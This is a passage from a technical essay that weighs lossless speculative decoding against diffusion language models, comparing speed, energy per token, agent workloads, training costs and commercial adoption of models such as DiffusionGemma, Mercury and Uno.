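The paper also compares Uno's 5,255 tokens per second at full load with 1,154 for Mercury 2 at ten requests, and concludes that Uno has 4.6 times the throughput. This comparison means little because a test with ten requests to a commercial service measures how fast it answers them, not how much text its chips can produce for all customers together.

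### Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion and the ideal sampler

Fu and colleagues measured self-speculation on Nvidia's GB200 with SPEED-Bench prompts. For one user, it was 3.3 times as fast as left-to-right decoding with the same weights. With an optimised kernel, it reached 1,015 tokens per second, or 3.97 times the left-to-right speed. It was also 2.4 times as fast as Qwen3-8B with EAGLE-3, although the target models were different.

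These tests covered only four of the benchmark's eleven categories: mathematics, programming, reasoning and multilingual text. The model drafts well in all four, averaging 8.69 tokens per round, compared with 6.82 over all eleven. If a round takes equally long for every kind of text, the speed-up over the whole benchmark would be about 3.1 times instead of 3.97. The tests also limited outputs to 1,024 tokens, so they provide little evidence about long reasoning traces. For servers with many concurrent requests, Fu's team recommends the left-to-right mode, which a server can switch to without loading another model.

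The same paper estimates that an ideal diffusion sampler could gain 76.5% more tokens per pass than self-speculation. The estimate uses the search described earlier, which looks for the fewest passes that reproduce a block the diffusion model has already written one token at a time. On 713 SPEED-Bench samples with blocks of 32, the search filled an average of 7.60 positions per denoising step. Each block also needs one pass to refresh its stored keys and values, which lowers the average to 6.02 tokens per pass. Self-speculation gained 6.82 tokens per round, or 3.41 per pass, and

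$$\frac{6.02}{3.41} = 1.765.$$

Self-speculation generates 6.82 tokens per round, close to the bound of 7.60, so most of the 76.5% gap comes from its second pass. The single-pass version generated 6.38 tokens per pass on another set of tests, slightly more than the supposed ceiling for diffusion. It is slower in practice because the number of positions it processes grows with the square of the draft length and its attention kernel is less optimised.

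The bound also varies with the text, from 3.5 positions per step in role-play to 11.3 in multilingual tasks. Practical samplers are far below it. Fu's team reached about 3 tokens per pass by filling positions above a confidence threshold. A small network trained to recognise correct predictions produced 1.3 times as many tokens at the same accuracy. Users therefore can't expect the 76.5%, which is a target for research.

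### Long contexts

With long contexts, even a busy server spends much of each pass reading stored keys and values. DiffusionGemma reads them once for every 20 or so tokens. Its developers expect this to help agents that work on long documents, but they have not tested it under realistic traffic. Speculative decoding benefits in the same way, and Ma and colleagues cite work in which its speed-up grew with batch size at long contexts.

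The formula from How To Scale Your Model gives a sense of the sizes involved. Take the earlier example of a dense 30-billion-parameter model on 16 TPU chips. Suppose that speculative decoding checks five positions to gain 3.36 tokens, and that diffusion processes 256 positions to gain 20. The average time per token for each user is then:

| Load | Plain decoding | Speculative decoding | Diffusion |
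|---|---|---|---|
| 256 requests, 8,192 tokens of context each | 21 ms | 12 ms | 63 ms |
| 64 requests, 32,768 tokens of context each | 18 ms | 7 ms | 16 ms |

Diffusion speeds up most with the change to fewer requests and longer contexts. It goes from taking three times as long as plain decoding to being slightly faster, but speculative decoding is still more than twice as fast as diffusion. These figures leave out drafting time, which would slow speculative decoding, and the arithmetic inside attention, which would slow diffusion most. They also assume a dense model; in a mixture-of-experts model, diffusion could process more tokens at once before arithmetic became the limit.

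### Energy per accepted token

Data centres often have a fixed power supply, so the energy per token determines how much text they can produce. Moving data is the expensive part. On a GH200, a chip of the same generation as the H100, reading one byte from memory takes about 93 picojoules, according to figures cited by Ma and colleagues, and a 16-bit operation about 0.5. Speculative decoding saves energy by spreading one reading of the weights over several tokens, but it also spends energy on drafts that the target rejects:

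$$\text{energy per token} = \frac{\text{energy for drafting} + \text{energy for checking}}{\text{tokens gained}}.$$

Ma's team measured this with the energy counter built into H100 and H200 chips. They ran 11 models in BF16 with greedy decoding, and compared each drafter with plain decoding at the same batch size. The best drafter for each model saved a median of 54% with one request. The table gives the best saving for four of the models on code prompts:

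| Model | Type | 1 request | 8 requests | 64 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 62% | 41% | 24% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Dense | 77% | 62% | 52% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Mixture of experts | 39% | 47% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | Mixture of experts | 32% | 48% | 51% |

In the dense models, savings shrink as the batch grows because the requests already share each reading of the weights. The two mixture-of-experts models save less at small batch sizes, but their savings shrink less as the batch grows. When there is only one request, each drafted token may need experts that the chip would not otherwise have read. In a large batch, the chip has probably already read most of those experts for other users' tokens, so checking another draft adds less reading.

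On a busy chip, long drafts can use more energy than they save. In measurements by Ma's team, arithmetic took as long as reading memory at about 316 operations per byte on an H100 and 163 on an H200. For a dense model in BF16, a drafter that submits 16 tokens per request would reach that point with about 20 requests on the H100 and 10 on the H200. Past that point, rejected tokens use arithmetic capacity that could have served other users.

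The software setup can distort such results. Production servers use CUDA graphs, which launch a recorded sequence of kernels at once instead of one by one. Plain decoding benefits more from this than speculative decoding, because it does less work per launch. With CUDA graphs off, drafting appeared to save 19 to 39 percentage points more energy than with them on, for mixture-of-experts models serving one request. Copying phrases from earlier text seemed to save energy on all of these models, but used more energy than plain decoding once the graphs were on. Speed-ups measured in research software may be inflated for the same reason.

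The study covers only left-to-right models, but the speeds above allow a rough estimate of diffusion's energy use. An H100 draws at most about 700 watts, so at 1,456 tokens per second DiffusionGemma uses no more than 0.48 joules per token. To match that, Gemma 4 would have to run on less than 98 watts without its drafter, or 146 with it. A chip that is constantly reading from memory is unlikely to draw so little, so diffusion probably saves energy for a single user. On a busy server, where arithmetic limits speed, DiffusionGemma is probably less efficient because it processes 13 positions per output token.

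## Whether lossless acceleration removes the reason to adopt diffusion models

A developer who replaces a left-to-right model with a diffusion model usually gives up some quality, and perhaps some of the readability of the model's reasoning. Lossless acceleration could make this exchange unattractive. The argument has three steps:

1. Developers would adopt diffusion models mainly for their speed.
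2. Lossless methods also speed up generation, without lowering quality or retraining the target model.
3. The speed advantage that diffusion still has is too small to justify the switch.

The third step doesn't follow from the first two. Whether it holds depends on how much faster diffusion models still are at the loads developers run, and on what switching would require of them.

### The cost of switching

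Adding a drafter takes little training. Sahoo and colleagues trained Uno's drafting weights for Qwen3-8B in about 32 hours on 32 H200 chips, or about 1,000 chip-hours. They needed 7 billion tokens for the model they built themselves, while Fu and colleagues used 300 billion for the stage that taught Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion to denoise text. A drafter also doesn't change the target model's weights, so the developer doesn't have to repeat earlier safety and quality tests.

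Converting language models to diffusion has so far lowered quality, including on the agent tasks that now matter most commercially. DiffusionGemma scored 7 to 15 points below Gemma 4 in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company, according to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*.

On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, Uno solved 68.4% of the tasks and DiffusionGemma solved 18.7%. This makes diffusion look even worse, but it isn't a clean comparison because the two models were built from different base models. Sahoo's team trained Uno's left-to-right weights on about 23 trillion tokens, then used reinforcement learning to produce specialists in mathematics, programming, tool use and web search, and merged them. Much of Uno's lead on agent tasks may come from this training. On AIME 2026, Gemma 4 scored 88.3% in DeepMind's tests, slightly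 above Uno's 86.3%. Gemma 4 with a good drafter is therefore the fairer comparison for DiffusionGemma.

### Agents and server load

Sahoo and colleagues argue that single-request speed is relevant in a narrow range of situations. One instruction to an agent can start several copies of a model, which branch, retry and call tools. When the server batches their requests, diffusion loses its speed advantage.

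Diffusion may provide a smaller speedup even for an agent that works alone. In the same team's tests, DiffusionGemma generated 28.9 tokens per pass on GSM8K but 5.6 on SWE-bench Verified. Each of its passes takes 2.77 times as long as one of Gemma 4's, so at 5.6 tokens per pass it would be about twice as fast as plain decoding, instead of seven times. Gemma 4 is already 1.5 times as fast with its drafter. The estimate is rough because programming tasks have longer contexts, and DiffusionGemma may have been slow because the tasks were too hard for it.

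Faster generation speeds up an agent's job less when the agent also has to wait for tools. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and in each step it generates 500 tokens and then waits five seconds for a tool. The job takes about 332 seconds at 303 tokens per second, Gemma 4's speed with its drafter, and about 267 seconds at DiffusionGemma's 1,456 tokens per second. Generation is almost five times as fast, but the whole job is only 1.24 times as fast.

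However, providers can keep batches small even if agents are popular, because they decide how many requests each machine handles and can charge more for handling fewer. People who run a model on their own computer usually have a batch size of one, which suits diffusion best. DeepMind's team cites tests by Unsloth, a software company, in which DiffusionGemma reached 2,000 tokens per second on an RTX 6000 workstation card.

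### Could the speed gap widen?

Diffusion samplers are far from their limit. An ideal one could generate 76.5% more tokens per pass than self-speculation, but Fu and colleagues call approaching that bound an open problem. In their results, lengthening blocks from 8 to 32 tokens raises the number of positions the ideal search fills per step from 4.2 to 7.6, but lowers the model's average score on ten tests from 65.4% to 61.8%. To get the full benefit, developers would need both a better sampler and models that are more accurate on long blocks.

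Hardware trends may also favor diffusion models. DeepMind's team expects chips' compute to keep growing faster than their memory bandwidth, which would leave more compute idle at any given load. If the ratio of compute to bandwidth doubled, DiffusionGemma could serve about twice as many requests before compute became the limit. A drafter that submits a single sequence would benefit less because longer drafts have diminishing returns, though wider draft trees could use some of the extra compute.

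The ratio of peak arithmetic to memory bandwidth doesn't rise with every new chip, however. Nvidia's H200 has the same peak arithmetic throughput as the H100 but more memory bandwidth, so it has less spare arithmetic capacity.

### Specialised chips and fast modes

Some specialised chips have much more memory bandwidth relative to compute. Cerebras, an American chip company, specifies up to 125 quadrillion operations per second for its WSE-3 and 21 quadrillion bytes per second of on-chip memory bandwidth. That is about 6 operations per byte, compared with 295 for the H100.

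Such a chip removes the bottleneck that diffusion was meant to avoid, so it has little unused computing capacity even with one user. By the same reasoning as for the H100, a pass over 256 tokens in a dense model would take about 43 times as long as a pass over one. If each 256-token pass yielded 20 tokens, diffusion would be about half as fast as plain decoding.

OpenAI used Cerebras chips to run GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small programming model it released in February 2026, and announced a speed of more than 1,000 tokens per second. Commercial diffusion models reach about the same speed on Nvidia's chips. Cerebras's WSE-3 chip has only 44 GB of on-chip memory, so a large model has to be split across many chips.

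In the same month, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that offered up to 2.5 times the output speed from the same model, at six times the standard price. Anthropic did not disclose the method, which could have involved smaller batches, better drafting, different hardware or a combination. At that price, lossless acceleration can still leave a market for a cheaper fast model.

### Reasons other than speed

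The argument's first step fails for developers who want text that a left-to-right model wouldn't write, because a lossless method reproduces that model's output.

Most of the DiffusionGemma team's case still rests on speed. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* calls low latency the principal advantage, then lists three others:

- **Revision.** Within a block, the model can correct an early word in the light of a later one, as in the arithmetic example and the Sudoku puzzles described earlier.
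- **Adjustable effort.** The model takes more steps on hard text than on easy text, and a user can lower the maximum number of steps to trade quality for speed.
- **Structured output.** When DiffusionGemma extracted data into JSON and corrected a Python program, it needed only two or three steps. For an output that filled a block, that would be 85 to 128 tokens per pass.

Left-to-right models have partial substitutes for all three. They can work out an answer in a reasoning trace before stating it, write a longer trace for a harder problem, and accept long drafts when the text is predictable. A drafter that copies from the prompt is well suited to code editing, where most of the text stays the same. DeepMind's examples compare diffusion with plain decoding, so they don't show how much of the advantage would remain if the left-to-right model used such a drafter.

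According to *Continuous diffusion language models*, one of the original attractions of diffusion was infilling, which means writing a missing passage to fit the text on both sides. Developers can train left-to-right models to infill by moving the missing passage to the end of each training text. They can also enforce a format such as JSON by blocking tokens that would break it. These techniques work less well when a constraint links distant parts of a text, because by the time the conflict appears, a left-to-right model may have already written text that makes the constraint impossible to satisfy.

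Training data may eventually matter more than decoding speed. Fu and colleagues note that diffusion models usually need much more data to match left-to-right models, yet learn better when data is scarce. These observations are compatible because diffusion training masks different words each time a text is repeated, so the model learns more from the repetition. In *Continuous diffusion language models*, Dieleman suggests that this data efficiency could become important in the longer term. A lab short of new text might then choose diffusion even if lossless acceleration made left-to-right models faster.

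Inception's *When Every Millisecond Matters* also lists control over output formats and a single framework for text, audio, images and video. Dieleman is sceptical of the second point, since developers can already combine different kinds of generator in one model fairly easily. As the page's title suggests, customers are mainly buying speed, so the first step of the argument is mostly right for today's products.

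### The cost of sampling in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning gives labs another reason to keep a left-to-right model. In its simplest form, the model writes many attempts, a program scores them, and training follows the gradient

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[A(x) \sum_i \nabla \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right].$$

Here p is the model in training and A(x) is how much better attempt x scored than average. The formula requires the attempts to come from p, as they do with an exact drafter. Lenient acceptance draws them from a different distribution, which introduces a bias unless the training program reweights the attempts.

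The probability of a diffusion model's finished text is hard to calculate, so developers need a substitute for it. Sahoo and colleagues point out that using one requires substantial changes to existing training methods. They add that during training the model generates its attempts in large batches, where diffusion is slowest.

If writing attempts takes a share f of the training time and a new method makes it s times as fast, the whole process becomes

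$$\frac{1}{1 - f + f/s}$$

times as fast. Uno's left-to-right model wrote 1.5 times as fast with drafting at a batch size of 64. At that value of s, the team's best result, a 40% faster training process, would mean that writing took about 86% of the time. If it took half, training would be only 20% faster. A diffusion model slower than plain decoding at these batch sizes would have an s below 1 and would lengthen training.

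A lab can still train a left-to-right model and convert it to a diffusion model at the end, as DeepMind's team did. The team also ran reinforcement learning in diffusion mode, which shows that such training works, but not that it takes as little compute as left-to-right training. Because labs can convert models, the training advantage of left-to-right models doesn't determine which kind a lab will sell.

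### Who has adopted diffusion

As of December 2026, none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has announced a flagship model that generates text by diffusion. In August, Dieleman wrote in *Continuous diffusion language models* that modern language models are "by and large, autoregressive".

Google has gone furthest of the three. The Decoder's *Inception launches Mercury 2, the first diffusion-based language reasoning model* reports that Google's earlier Gemini Diffusion performed about as well as Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, and that Google had since gone quiet about the project. Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026 as an experimental model with open weights. According to its *Technical Report*, outside developers had adapted it within weeks for multilingual speech recognition and for drafting radiology reports. Nvidia has released the Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion weights.

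The main commercial seller of diffusion language models is Inception Labs, whose investors include Microsoft and Nvidia. Microsoft Azure's *Mercury-2* page offers one of Inception's models to Azure customers. Inception says in *Introducing Mercury 2.5* that dozens of enterprises have put Mercury 2 into production and that usage has grown more than tenfold since launch. Inception's customers work in search, voice and coding, where users notice a one-second delay.

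Mercury 3 followed on 19 October 2026. According to Inception's *Diffusion at Scale*, it generates 1,068 tokens per second on Nvidia chips, which is as fast as Mercury 1 even though it is more than 40 times the size. It outperforms GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, the speed-optimised models from OpenAI and Anthropic, on a range of benchmarks while running 4 to 8 times as fast. This shows that diffusion can compete with speed-optimised models, but it is not evidence about the largest models.

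The comparison implies that the two competing models generate about 130 to 270 tokens per second. Their developers have not disclosed whether the models already use drafters. If they do, Mercury is faster than both even with their lossless acceleration. The services may also run on different chips and under different loads.

Mercury 3's output costs $0.70 per million tokens, or half that during the launch. At full price, one user receiving 1,068 tokens per second would pay $2.69 an hour for output. High-end Nvidia chips rent for a few dollars an hour each, and a model of this size may need several. Inception also earns money from input tokens, but it is probably either serving several users per machine at this speed or selling below cost. If it is serving several users per machine, diffusion can stay fast at higher loads than DiffusionGemma's unoptimised software suggests.

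Mercury 3 isn't clearly cheaper than its rivals, though. Hiner (2026), in *Why Inception's Mercury 3 upends AI economics*, says its discounted input price of $0.10 per million tokens matches theirs, but the full price is twice that. Constantin (2026), in *Inception's Mercury 3*, presents it as a model built for speed, which fits the view that speed is still the selling point of diffusion models.

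### Whether diffusion drafters prepare the way

Diffusion drafters could make a later switch to diffusion easier or remove the need for it. They give engineers experience training and serving models that fill in whole blocks. DeepMind's team and vLLM's developers have already added a setting that lets left-to-right and two-way attention run in the same batch, so one server can handle both denoising and ordinary passes.

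Fu and colleagues see the two approaches as complementary. They trained with diffusion loss weights from 0.1 to 1, and both the left-to-right and diffusion modes scored best at 0.3. Their model can switch modes as the load changes. DeepMind's team suggests sending each request to whichever of DiffusionGemma's two modes suits its difficulty and urgency. Users of a dual-mode model can switch to diffusion by changing a setting instead of training a new model.

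There is currently little reason to drop the left-to-right check, because doing so would make generation slower. Nemotron's diffusion mode produces 2.57 tokens per pass, while self-speculation produces 5.99 per round, or about 3 per pass, with similar accuracy. A much better diffusion sampler could reverse this, and organisations that already run dual-mode models could then switch quickly.

Drafters for a frozen model do less to prepare for a move to diffusion models. Uno's adapters learn to guess a short block in a single step, and even within that block each position can use only the positions before it. Turning off the check on these guesses would produce poor text, and the model still couldn't revise an early word based on a later one.

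Sahoo and colleagues nevertheless leave open one reason to adopt diffusion models. Their sampler can take additional denoising steps, and they ask whether enough steps might produce better text than the left-to-right weights. If so, they argue, developers should turn off the left-to-right check, because it would limit quality to that of the original model. Losslessness is attractive only while the reference model is the best available. They have not tested whether additional steps would produce better text than the left-to-right weights.

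### What would strengthen each side

The most useful experiment would start from one left-to-right model and produce two fast versions, one with the best available drafter and one converted to diffusion. It would compare them on the same chips, at loads ranging from one request to a full server, and include long agent tasks. If the diffusion version matched the original model's scores and remained at least twice as fast per user as the drafter version while serving dozens of requests at once, the third step of the argument would fail. If it was faster only when serving a single user, or only on easy text, the argument would hold for most cloud services but not for personal computers.

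Prices are indirect evidence. Cheaper fast modes for left-to-right models would suggest that drafting and better chips are meeting the demand for speed. If Inception kept its prices low after its launch discount ended and usage kept growing, that would suggest diffusion is economical at realistic loads.

The evidence would be stronger if a leading lab chose a diffusion model for its flagship, especially if it gave a reason other than speed. Better results from limited training data, or clear gains on tasks that require revision, would give labs a reason to adopt diffusion that lossless acceleration can't remove. If labs instead kept training diffusion drafters but retained the left-to-right check even after samplers improved, they would be using diffusion to speed up decoding without changing how their models generate text.
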